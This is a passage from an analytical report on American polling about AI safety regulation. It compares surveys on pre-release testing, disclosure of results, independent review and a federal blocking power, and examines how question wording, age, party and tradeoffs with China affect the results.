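The parties can divide over AI policy even when no sponsor is named. Without Sanders's name, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported the stock fund, a gap of 23 points. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, in which about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. So the agreement on Verasight's three rules can't be due only to the lack of a named sponsor, and the rules themselves must also appeal to both parties.

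The Institute for Family Studies' May poll suggests that naming the White House shifts support in the opposite partisan direction from naming Sanders. In that poll, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported White House vetting, while the two groups equally supported evaluations described without mentioning the White House. The institute had predicted both results. This is weaker evidence than the Sanders experiment because the two questions also proposed different policies.

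The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, found that the gap between parties varied across three forms of government testing. On June 10–11 it asked 1,007 likely voters about each form and gave arguments for and against it. According to *AI Toplines* (2026), 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported the national security testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies. Support for a formal review process that White House officials were considering was 66% among Republicans and 64% among Democrats. Support for a bill in Congress with no named sponsor was 72% in both parties.

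The emphasis on national security may explain the nine-point gap on existing tests better than reactions to the sponsor do, since Republicans were also more supportive of export controls on AI, by 72% to 61%. The lack of a gap on the bill fits the sponsor explanation, but if people were reacting to the sponsor, the question about White House officials should have produced a large gap, and it didn't.

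Nobody has tested whether naming a sponsor, as the Sanders experiment did, would change support for Verasight's three rules. Two of the rules place the duty on companies and name no politician. The third gives a blocking power to "the federal government", which Trump led at the time, and 83% of Democrats still supported it. Most of them were presumably thinking of the government as a permanent institution. If a sponsor's name reduced Republican support for the blocking power by 11 points, as it did for the stock fund, 69% of Republicans would still support it.

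### Differences by age

Age divided Verasight's respondents more than party did, at least on disclosure and independent review.

| Survey and answer | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight: strongly support disclosure | 47% | 52% | 57% | 63% |
| Verasight: oppose disclosure | 17% | 13% | 10% | 4% |
| Verasight: strongly support independent review | 45% | 51% | 54% | 60% |
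| Verasight: oppose independent review | 16% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Verasight: strongly support the blocking power | 41% | 40% | 47% | 52% |
| Verasight: oppose the blocking power | 20% | 23% | 19% | 17% |
| Verasight: companies' proposals mainly benefit the companies | 53% | 43% | 39% | 39% |
| Verasight: government should have the final say | 58% | 45% | 44% | 52% |
| Annenberg: government has done too little | 74% | 64% | 67% | 70% |

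Opposition to disclosure was about four times as common among the youngest adults as among the oldest, a gap of 13 points. The margin of error on that gap would be around five points even if each group made up only about a fifth of the sample. But most of the young opponents were only mildly opposed. Among adults under 30, 2% strongly opposed disclosure, compared with 5% of those aged 30 to 49.

Total opposition to the blocking power differed by only three points between the youngest and oldest groups, which is within sampling error. Younger Americans were less supportive of the other two rules than older Americans, and party can't explain that gap. Younger Americans lean Democratic, and Democrats were slightly more supportive of the rules, so party alone would make the young more supportive.

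Other polls found a similar age pattern. In a June survey by the AI Policy Institute (2026), 74% of voters aged 18 to 34 and 94% of those 65 and over wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Among the youngest group, 13% were not sure and 13% disagreed, while 2% of the oldest group disagreed. The institute used volunteer panels, but Fox News drew its sample at random from a national voter file and also found an age gap. Balara reports that 69% of voters under 30 in the Fox News poll called AI regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. The gap is therefore unlikely to exist only among people who sign up for surveys.

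The pattern is puzzling because the young don't seem to trust AI companies more or want less government action. In Verasight's poll, they were the most suspicious of companies' motives, at 53% compared with 39% of the oldest group. Part of this gap reflects a greater willingness to answer, since 24% of the young and 38% of the oldest said they were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, the figures were about 71% and 64%, which halves the gap. In Annenberg's survey, 74% of the young and 70% of the oldest thought the government had done too little. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the young seem about as dissatisfied as the oldest.

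Several explanations are possible, but none has been tested. Verasight has not published how support for the rules varies with people's fears, use of AI or trust in institutions.

The most promising explanation for the age gap is that younger adults worry about different harms. Only 34% of adults under 30 were very concerned about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, compared with 59% of those 65 and over. The gap was similar for AI escaping human control (34% and 56%), but the two groups were almost equally concerned about job losses (44% and 47%). Safety tests do not measure job losses, so people who fear weapons or loss of control have more reason to care about the results. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found stronger support for safety-oriented regulation among people who saw AI as riskier.

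This would also help explain the Annenberg result, because "regulate" can cover jobs, the environment and other issues. In that survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm employment and 67% expected it to harm the environment, compared with 50% and 35% of the oldest group. Young adults were also the most likely to support the stock fund in Verasight's poll, a proposal to share AI's profits that is unrelated to safety testing. When the question didn't name Sanders, 81% of them supported the fund, compared with 62% of those 65 and over.

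General mistrust might also play a part. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 36% of 18- to 34-year-olds trusted neither party to bring down the cost of living, more than the share who trusted the Democrats or the share who trusted the Republicans. People with that outlook may see little point in requiring companies to publish results they expect to be misleading. But in Verasight's poll, adults under 30 were also the most likely to want the government to have the final say, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket distrust of authority.

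Familiarity with AI may also help explain the age gap, but use alone does not. In the oldest group, 34% never used AI tools, compared with 16% of the youngest. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that regular users were less negative about AI's effect on the country, even after accounting for age, party and other traits. Yet 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over.

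Young people may also choose milder answers. When Verasight asked about AI and privacy, for instance, 23% of them reported "a great deal" of anxiety and 46% reported "some", compared with 37% and 32% of the oldest group. This could explain why fewer young people expressed strong support, but not why more of them were opposed.

### Change since the spring

Annenberg had asked the same question about government regulation from February 17 to March 20. The share answering "too little" was 65% then and 68% in the summer. The increase, 2.5 points before rounding, is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2 points).

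Most respondents took part both times, so Annenberg could also compare the answers of the same 1,241 people. This usually gives a more precise estimate, because differences between the two samples no longer matter. The increase was 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.1. This again narrowly misses significance, so a modest rise is quite possible.

The share answering "too little" went from 53% to 58% among Republicans and from 77% to 80% among Democrats. Both changes are within the margin of error, and the party gap stayed about the same.

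The survey could detect a large shift. Over the same months, opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose by 12 points, from 49% to 61%. Annenberg began its summer interviews four days after the government ordered limits on Anthropic's models, so a large public reaction to that dispute would probably have shown up in the answers about regulation, though a small one might not have.

Comparing different polls is a much less reliable way to measure change. In a survey of registered voters on June 1–4, reported by Columbia Gorge News (2026), only 45% said there was too little government regulation of AI. Treating that poll and Annenberg's as a series would suggest a 23-point jump within weeks, even though responses to Annenberg's own repeated question barely changed in four months.

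## How the wording of a question changes the result

Verasight didn't offer a "not sure" answer. Its questions were also one-sided, with no argument against any of the three rules and no milder alternative. A two-sided question would have given the case for and against each rule, or asked people to choose between the rule and something else. Some phrases, such as "independent" and "found to pose a risk", were also likely to attract support by themselves.

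Survey researchers study the effects of wording by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question and comparing the answers. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews this work, including experiments on "don't know" answers, balanced questions and the tendency to agree.

### The tendency to agree

Some people agree with almost anything a pollster says, a habit researchers call acquiescence. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) cites more than five decades of research showing that acquiescence distorts answers to agree/disagree questions. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* warns that surveys can overstate belief in a false claim when agreeing means endorsing it. It examined 28 studies that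 asked about such claims, and 27 of them used agree/disagree, yes/no or true/false answers.

In 1974, the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, asked some people to agree or disagree with a statement about women in politics and asked others to choose between two opposing views. The two versions produced different results. According to *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988), the difference generally reappeared when the survey repeated the test in 1982.

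Verasight's questions were less prone to this problem because they mentioned opposition as well as support. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who did much of the early research, used a question about a law requiring people to turn down their heating in a fuel shortage. Adding "or do you oppose such a law?" balances that question in form, but it still gives no reason to oppose the law. Verasight's wording was also balanced only in form.

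Other answers in the survey suggest that most respondents were not agreeing automatically. When Verasight asked whether they agreed with nine statements about AI, 55% disagreed that they trust AI tools to give accurate information, and 60% disagreed that AI is having a positive impact on society. The question about the public stock fund was also one-sided and had no "not sure" option, yet about a third of respondents opposed the fund. Automatic agreement may have added a few points to the 89%, but it can't account for most of it.

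### Opinions made up on the spot

People also answer questions about subjects they have never considered. Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had flipped a coin. Converse estimated that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would do so.

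Converse proposed that the public consisted mainly of people with firm opinions, who never changed sides, and people without opinions, who answered at random. This model almost perfectly fit the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. It fit the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

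The model can also provide a rough estimate of how many people had firm opinions. If a share s of the public has them and everyone else flips a coin, the share taking the same side twice is

s + (1 − s) / 2.

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so about 30% of people would have had a firm opinion on a typical question. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 analysis of the same series of interviews, rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had real attitudes on policy. It argued that a person's answers can vary over time without being random.

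Converse found that people's answers were less stable on subjects far from their daily lives, such as foreign policy, than on jobs. Testing AI models before release is also remote from most people's lives, so some of Verasight's respondents probably made up their answers on the spot. But if those answers had been random, they would have pulled the result toward 50%. Even if everyone else supported the rule, about half of the random answers would have opposed it, so support could reach 89% only if no more than 22% of respondents answered at random.

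If many respondents had no opinion beforehand, most of them must have leaned toward support. This is plausible, since someone who has never thought about AI testing can decide in a few seconds that dangerous products ought to be tested. That answer is reasonable, but the person might change it after hearing an objection.

Nobody has published results from asking the same people Verasight's questions twice. The share of people who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center there was "too little" regulation barely changed between spring and summer, but individuals may still have changed their minds, because switches in opposite directions cancel each other out.

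### Adding a "not sure" option

Schuman and Presser found that many people say "don't know" if a pollster offers that answer but give an opinion if it isn't offered. They called these people "floaters". The General Social Survey tested this in 1974 with a question about how courts treat criminals, and a repeat in 1982 generally found an effect again.

Researchers disagree about whether pollsters should offer a "no opinion" option. Some think it encourages people with real opinions to avoid the effort of expressing them, while others think that leaving it out forces people without opinions to invent them.

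Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested how offering a "don't know" option changes survey results. They asked 4,810 Americans from an online panel about eight policies, including abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax, and offered the option to a random half. That half chose "don't know" or skipped the question 15% of the time. The other half could also skip questions but did so only 10 times out of 19,240. Average support for the policies was 67.3% without the option and 58.8% with it.

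Among people who gave an opinion, offering "don't know" shifted the balance between supporters and opponents by only about one point on average, which was not statistically significant. The largest shift on any policy was three points, on COVID vaccine mandates. Opinions shifted more among people who knew little about politics, by as much as 10 points on the estate tax, where 38.5% of those offered "don't know" chose it.

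Offering an unsure option can change a result considerably. In Verasight's own survey, between 33% and 56% of respondents chose it on the three later questions about companies' motives and who should judge safety. Those questions required more background knowledge than the ones about the rules, such as whether companies should publish test results, and the 56% came from a question about one particular dispute.

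The following estimates assume that supporters and opponents of the rules would have been equally likely to switch to "not sure".

| Share choosing "not sure" | Where that share comes from | Support for disclosure or review | Support for the blocking power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | ARI's question on independent audits | 82% | 75% |
| 16% | AI Policy Institute's question on mandatory tests | 75% | 68% |
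| 33% | Verasight's question on companies' motives | 60% | 54% |
| 56% | Verasight's question on the Anthropic dispute | 39% | 36% |

The first two rows are the most realistic because they come from questions about similar rules. Based on those rows, a "not sure" option would probably have lowered support for disclosure and independent review to about 75 to 82%, and opposition from about 11% to 9 or 10%.

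The lack of an option for people with no opinion could also exaggerate opposition among young adults, if they were more likely than older adults to have no opinion and those without one answered at random. The evidence that young adults are more often unsure is mixed. They were less likely than the oldest adults to be unsure about companies' motives in Verasight's survey, but more likely to be unsure about an AI "off switch" in the AI Policy Institute's June poll.

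### The AI Policy Institute's two-sided questions

The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, ran its June poll of likely voters about a week before Verasight's survey. It kept people who failed attention checks in its opt-in sample but gave them less weight. Even so, its poll is useful because several of its questions gave arguments on both sides:

- On government testing, the institute explained that federal experts had been working with companies to test advanced models for national security risks before release. Supporters said this would catch serious risks early. Critics said it could give the government "too much influence over private technology companies" and slow American AI development. Voters supported the testing by 59% to 23%, with 18% not sure.
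- On formal review, the institute described a possible executive order creating a more formal safety review before release. Supporters compared powerful AI to other products that could affect public safety, while opponents warned of red tape, slower innovation and officials controlling which products reached the public. Voters supported the review by 65% to 19%, with 15% not sure.
- On mandatory tests, the institute described a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. Supporters said it would prevent large-scale harm and stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe technology. Opponents said it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Voters supported the bill by 71% to 13%, with 16% not sure.

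Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose government testing (28% to 18%) and formal review (24% to 18%), but opposition to the bill was about the same in both parties. Excluding unsure respondents, about 67% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans supported government testing. The warning about government influence may have swayed Democrats more while Trump was president, though the institute did not test this.

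All three questions gave voters a reason to say no, but the opposing arguments were less vivid than the supporting ones. The institute mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks when describing government testing, before it presented either side's case. The opposing arguments were general warnings about innovation and government control, and they always came last. A more concrete objection might have reduced support further.

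Question order may also have raised support for the bill. If the published numbering reflects the order in which people answered, the question about the bill came 20 places after the one about government testing. In between, voters were asked about losing control of AI, an off switch and protection for whistleblowers. But order can't be the whole explanation, because the proposal in the next question, to give the government's AI testing center a permanent basis in law, received only 64% support.

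AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of framing the question. The questions also described different policies, so this range does not isolate the effect of wording.

### What happens when people have to choose

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters whether companies should have to submit their most advanced models for a government safety review before release, or should decide for themselves whether to let the government test their models. Voters chose required review by 65% to 22%, and 14% were not sure. Democrats preferred it by 70% to 19% and Republicans by 62% to 24%, even though Trump had chosen the voluntary approach just over a week earlier. Support for required review was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%.

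The AI Policy Institute's question provides better evidence than ARI's similar one from May that most voters want a legal requirement, at least when the government does the testing. The government was the tester in both of the Institute's options, so they differed mainly in whether companies had to take part. ARI's options also differed in who did the testing.

The same poll shows how much the alternative offered can affect a result. Voters preferred a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than existing ones to no regulation, by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. The same voters answered both questions, which described the ban in almost identical words.

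The same effect was smaller for data centers. Respondents were more likely to choose a local ban when the alternative was allowing data centers without AI rules (57%) than when it was allowing them with safety rules for the AI inside (38%).

Support for mandatory safety measures depended less on the alternative. 78% of voters chose them over no regulation and 66% chose them over the ban, so at least 44% must have chosen them both times (78 + 66 − 100). Verasight gave its respondents no alternative to consider, so someone who "supports" independent review may think it is the best policy available or only that it is better than doing nothing.

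### Comparing the polls without the undecided

Verasight's 89% includes everybody, while most of the other polls let people say they were unsure. To compare them, it helps to leave out the unsure and calculate support among people who took a side:

support / (support + opposition).

Among respondents who took a side, support was about 72% in the AI Policy Institute's question on government testing (59 / (59 + 23)), 77% for formal review, and 85% for mandatory tests. When the choice was between required and voluntary review, 75% of those with a preference chose required review.

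One-sided questions in other polls mostly produced higher figures. Support for independent audits among ARI's Republican voters rises from 85% to 92%. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, support for White House safety vetting rises from 82% to 95%, though that poll's middle answer was "neutral", which is not quite the same as undecided. The institute's article mentions no argument against vetting, so that question was probably one-sided too.

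The voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute also answered three agree/disagree questions that included no opposing arguments. Of these voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Excluding those who were unsure, agreement was between 91% and 93%. The same voters gave the two-sided proposals 72% to 85% support, so differences between samples cannot explain the gap, although differences between the proposals could.

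Republicans' answers on federal testing allow a closer comparison. ARI asked about Trump's testing plan without giving an argument against it, and 86% of Republican voters with an opinion supported the plan. The AI Policy Institute asked about much the same kind of testing but included arguments on both sides, and 78% of Republicans with an opinion supported it.

The eight-point gap is barely larger than its margin of error of about seven points. ARI also mentioned Trump, which probably encouraged Republicans to support the plan, so the effect of the arguments alone may be smaller than eight points.

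Verasight's 89% is close to the results of other one-sided questions. The AI Policy Institute's figures suggest that if Verasight had included opposing arguments, support among people with an opinion might have been between the low 70s and the mid-80s. With a "not sure" option as well, support among all respondents might have been about 60 to 70%. That would still be a large majority, but it would not look nearly unanimous.

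This is only a rough guide, because the proposals differed in ways that could matter more than the wording. None of the institute's two-sided questions was about publishing test results. The main objection in those questions, that the government would gain too much control, is weaker against a rule that makes companies publish results. The institute's questions on testing and review also involved government officials, whereas Verasight specified independent evaluators, whom people tend to trust more. Support for Verasight's first two rules might therefore fall less than these figures suggest.

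The samples also differed, since Verasight surveyed adults and the AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters, who probably follow politics more closely. Leaving out unsure respondents assumes they would split the same way as everyone else if they had to choose. Elkjær and Wlezien's results suggest this assumption is usually fair for a whole sample, but less so for people who know little about the subject. To measure the effect of the arguments properly, a pollster would need to give the same proposal to random halves of one sample and include the arguments for only one half.

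### Surveys that brief people first

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents much more information than an ordinary poll does. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its survey of 1,202 adults, conducted from July 30 to August 7 that year. Respondents read briefings on each proposal and rated arguments for and against it before giving their final answer. Experts from each side reviewed the material for accuracy and balance and checked that it contained the strongest arguments.

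The proposals concerned AI that makes important decisions about people, such as on loans, hiring or health insurance, not the most powerful models specifically. After reading the arguments, 79% supported requiring these programs to pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. Support was 78% for letting the government audit programs already in use, and 74% for requiring companies to tell the government, if asked, how they had trained the programs. Because that last rule involves reporting privately to the government, support for it is weak evidence of support for publishing safety results.

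Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against testing and audits convincing, including the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favor convincing. At least 36% must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing (59 + 77 − 100). Some may have approved of every argument they read, but respondents still had to choose at the end, and most chose regulation.

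The Program for Public Consultation asked about the same policies again in a national survey of 2,509 adults on February 11–26, 2026. Its *Bipartisan Majorities in the Battlegrounds Agree* (2026) reports 78% support for government tests and 74% for audits. Among Democrats, 82% supported the tests, as did 78% of Republicans. The program says respondents in its earlier surveys read briefings and arguments, but it doesn't say whether respondents in this one did. If the 2026 respondents saw no arguments, support was no lower among people who read strong objections in 2025 than among people who read none in 2026.

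This comparison is the best evidence that support for AI testing does not collapse when people hear arguments against it. The two surveys were about six months apart, so a change in opinion could have hidden an effect of the arguments. But support for government tests was also 81% in the program's March 2024 survey, which suggests opinion on this proposal was fairly stable.

The program also surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts from May 27 to June 25. Support ranged from 71% to 85% for government tests and from 58% to 77% for audits. Majorities of both parties supported both proposals in every state and district.

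That agreement was partly a result of how the program picked its questions. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the program chose policies that had already drawn support from both parties in its in-depth surveys. The results show that agreement on these policies extended to competitive areas, but not how often the parties agree about AI regulation in general. Choosing proposals for their earlier popularity also makes a slight drop in support likely when pollsters ask again, because some of the first high results will have been due to chance.

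All of these surveys used opt-in panels, including one from Cint, the company that supplied the AI Policy Institute's respondents. Any weakness in Cint's panel could affect both groups' results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent samples.

### Picking policies from a list

Two weeks before it asked about the three rules, Verasight tried a very different kind of question. On June 3–8, it showed 1,000 adults a list and asked them to check everything they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt to address AI. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports the results:

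| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centers to pay all Americans a dividend | 39.9% |
| Free retraining for all workers | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
| Remove tax breaks for data centers | 35.9% |
| Tie student loan payments to employment and income | 24.5% |
| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

No policy received even half as much support as disclosure, although free retraining would almost certainly win a large majority in a support-or-oppose question. The checkbox format explains much of this gap. A person may like a policy but not care enough to check its box, so an empty box does not mean opposition. Respondents checked about two boxes on average, since the shares add up to about 200%.

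The list did not include safety testing, disclosure or independent review, so it cannot show how people would rank those rules against jobs or taxes. The answers do suggest that few people want no action on AI. The 8.7% who chose "do nothing" are close to the 8% of voters who preferred no regulation to mandatory safety measures in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Both figures are near the 11% who opposed disclosure in Verasight's later survey, where people had only one proposal to accept or reject.

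A 2025 Gallup survey also found more support for the principle of having AI rules than for specific ways of applying it. Nearly all respondents (97%) agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When asked who should make them, 54% chose the US government and 53% chose companies working together, so some people must have chosen both. More people (72%) said independent experts should conduct safety tests.

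### The polls side by side

In this table, the "without unsure" column leaves out people who were unsure or neutral, and dates without a year are in 2026.

| Poll and sponsor | Dates | Sample | Type of question | Proposal and result | Support without unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, self-funded | June 18–19 | 1,690 adults | One-sided, no "not sure" | Publish test results: 89% support, 11% oppose | 89% |
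| Same | Same | Same | Same | Independent review: 89% support, 12% oppose | 89% |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | Federal blocking power: 81% support, 19% oppose | 81% |
| MassINC Polling Group, for Anthropic | Summer | 1,264 Massachusetts voters | One-sided | Explain how companies handle major risks: 86% support, 8% oppose | 91% |
| Morning Consult, for ARI | May 8–10 | 750 Republican voters | One-sided | Independent audits: 85% support, 7% oppose | 92% |
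| Same | Same | Same | One-sided, names Trump | Federal testing: 76% support, 12% oppose | 86% |
| Same | Same | Same | One-sided | Power to delay a release: 81% yes, 8% no | 91% |
| YouGov, for the Institute for Family Studies | May 7 | 1,000 Americans, results for voters | Probably one-sided | White House vetting: 82% support, 4% oppose | 95% |
| AI Policy Institute, self-funded | June 10–11 | 1,007 likely voters | Two-sided, with arguments | Government testing: 59% support, 23% oppose | 72% |
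| Same | Same | Same | Same | Formal review: 65% support, 19% oppose | 77% |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | Mandatory tests: 71% support, 13% oppose | 85% |
| Same | Same | Same | Choice between policies | Required review 65%, voluntary review 22% | 75% |
| Same | Same | Same | Agree or disagree | Guaranteed off switch: 86% agree, 6% disagree | 93% |
| Program for Public Consultation | July 30–August 7, 2025 | 1,202 adults | Two-sided, after a briefing | Government tests for AI that makes important decisions: 79% support | Not given |
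| Program for Public Consultation | February 11–26 | 2,509 adults | No briefing described | Same proposal: 78% support | Not given |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adults | Rating of the government's record | Too little regulation 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% | Not comparable |
| Verasight, self-funded | June 3–8 | 1,000 adults | Pick from a list | Tax and dividend 39.9%, do nothing 8.7% | Not comparable |
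| Gallup | 2025 | Americans | Choice of who should test | Independent experts should conduct safety tests: 72% | Not comparable |

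## Whether support holds against costs and affects votes

Most of the questions compared so far asked only whether people approve of a rule, and respondents give up nothing by approving. People who approve of independent review may reject it if it means giving something up, or they may accept that tradeoff but vote on other issues. Verasight measured only approval. Other pollsters asked whether people would accept slower AI development or a smaller lead over China, and some asked how much AI affects their votes.

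### Slower development

In the Fox News poll of May 15–18, 80% of registered voters thought AI regulation should put protecting the public first, and 19% chose promoting innovation. Balara also reports that 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Neither question specified what voters would lose. A voter could choose protection and assume innovation would continue as before, or call regulation urgent without ranking it against anything else.

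Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults in a 2025 Gallup poll wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. Gallup didn't say which rules it meant, so some respondents may have pictured something much milder than a review before release.

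Gallup does not appear to have repeated the question in 2026. The closest equivalent is in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,202 adults from September 24–27. In it, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Among people with an opinion, support was about 91%, compared with 90% in Gallup's survey.

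Quinnipiac's proposal resembles Verasight's rule on independent review, which 89% supported, but is stricter because a company would have to meet a standard, not just undergo a review. Mentioning slower development therefore seems to have reduced support for the idea very little.

Many Americans don't regard slower development as a drawback. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults held that view in a late-September AP-NORC survey, while 8% thought development was too slow. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. These people may find a rule more attractive if it slows AI down.

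A harder test of support would name a benefit people would not want to lose. The AI Policy Institute's June report summarizes what critics of regulation think early rules would sacrifice, including faster drug discovery, wider access to legal and medical expertise, and tools that let small businesses compete with large ones. Gallup and Quinnipiac mentioned none of these in their questions.

### Falling behind China

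Opponents of regulation most often warn that it would make the United States lose ground to China. They argue that reviews and required fixes would delay American models but not Chinese ones. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) names President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks among those who have argued that regulation endangers America's lead.

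Part of the industry has paid to promote this view. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its backers hold that regulation helps China and protects established companies from competition. Other industry leaders disagree. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to slow development of the most advanced models and called for stronger safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

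The public is only moderately worried about the United States falling behind China in AI. In Verasight's June survey, 25% were very concerned, 40% somewhat concerned and 35% not at all concerned. Only 10 to 15% were unconcerned about each of the five other dangers in the same question, which included cyberattacks, job losses and loss of control.

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a June 22–28 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important and 34% called it somewhat important. The combined 77% is close to the 79% in Gallup's 2025 survey who thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC survey, slightly under half of adults considered competing with China extremely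 or very important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

The warning about losing a lead also depends on people thinking there is one. In Pew's survey, only 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China, 36% thought China was more advanced, 18% said they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. It is hard to predict how this affects support for regulation. Someone who thinks China is ahead might want fewer rules so that American companies can catch up, or might see no lead to protect.

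Concern about China also divides Republicans and Democrats, who agreed on Verasight's rules. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said leading in AI was extremely or very important, a gap of 20 points. The party gap on each of Verasight's three rules was four points or less. An opponent who wanted to weaken Republican support for a review requirement would therefore probably do better to talk about China than about innovation.

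The age gap is even wider. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over, but 26% of those under 30, considered American leadership extremely or very important. Two Fox News polls suggest that this gap can change which age group favors caution. In May, 88% of the oldest voters and 66% of those under 30 chose protecting the public over promoting innovation. An earlier poll offered a choice between a careful approach to AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). About eight in ten voters again chose caution, but voters under 30 were more likely to do so than those 65 and over. The mention of China probably explains some of the reversal, though the questions also differed in other ways.

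In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might mean giving up the lead to China, whereas Fox News did not tell voters that a careful approach would put the country behind. A majority in the Change Research poll still preferred the rules. Swartz reports that Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but that more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

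A Politico poll in September found weaker support. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of the poll's respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether slowing down to reduce that risk was acceptable if it might mean falling behind. Trump voters were especially keen to keep a lead.

| Poll | Cost or alternative in the question | Chose caution | Chose speed or opposed the rule |
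|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Possibly giving up the lead to China | A majority | A minority |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Promoting innovation | 80% | 19% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Possibly falling behind other countries | Split | Split |
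| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% | 9% |

Support for caution is close to 80% or above when the only downside is slower development, and lower when people must accept that the country might fall behind. The difference between Change Research's and Politico's results may come from the kind of caution they described. "Stricter rules" could include some that would hardly delay a company, while slowing down is itself a delay. Blocking one model that officials have found dangerous would also be a smaller restriction than slowing the whole industry, so support for the blocking power in Verasight's poll might hold up better than support for a general slowdown did.

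These polls can only show whether people would accept a loss if it happened, and their answers to a hypothetical question may differ from their reaction to a real Chinese breakthrough. The polls can't show whether the industry's argument is right, because that depends on how long reviews take, how far ahead American companies are and what rules China imposes on its own developers.

The argument also applies more to some of Verasight's three rules than to others. A required review could delay every powerful model, a power to block models would delay only those that officials stopped, and disclosure would delay hardly any. A poll that attached the same warning about China to all three would exaggerate how much disclosure would delay models.

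### State laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, but states such as California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. Many AI companies and investors want Congress to stop states from passing such laws, which is called preemption. They object to following different rules in different states.

In its June poll, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters which of three arrangements came closest to their view:

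| | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law | 50% | 54% | 47% | 48% |
| Let states set their own rules regardless | 20% | 19% | 20% | 22% |
| Bar states from regulating AI | 16% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| Not sure | 14% | 11% | 13% | 19% |

*National Tracking Poll* (2025), from the technology industry group TechNet, appears to conflict with this result. Of the 1,978 registered voters it surveyed that November, 75% wanted a single national policy on AI development. But people can want a national policy and still want states to act until there is one, as half of voters did in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Another 16% in that poll would bar states from acting at all, so about two-thirds seem willing to let federal law take over eventually.

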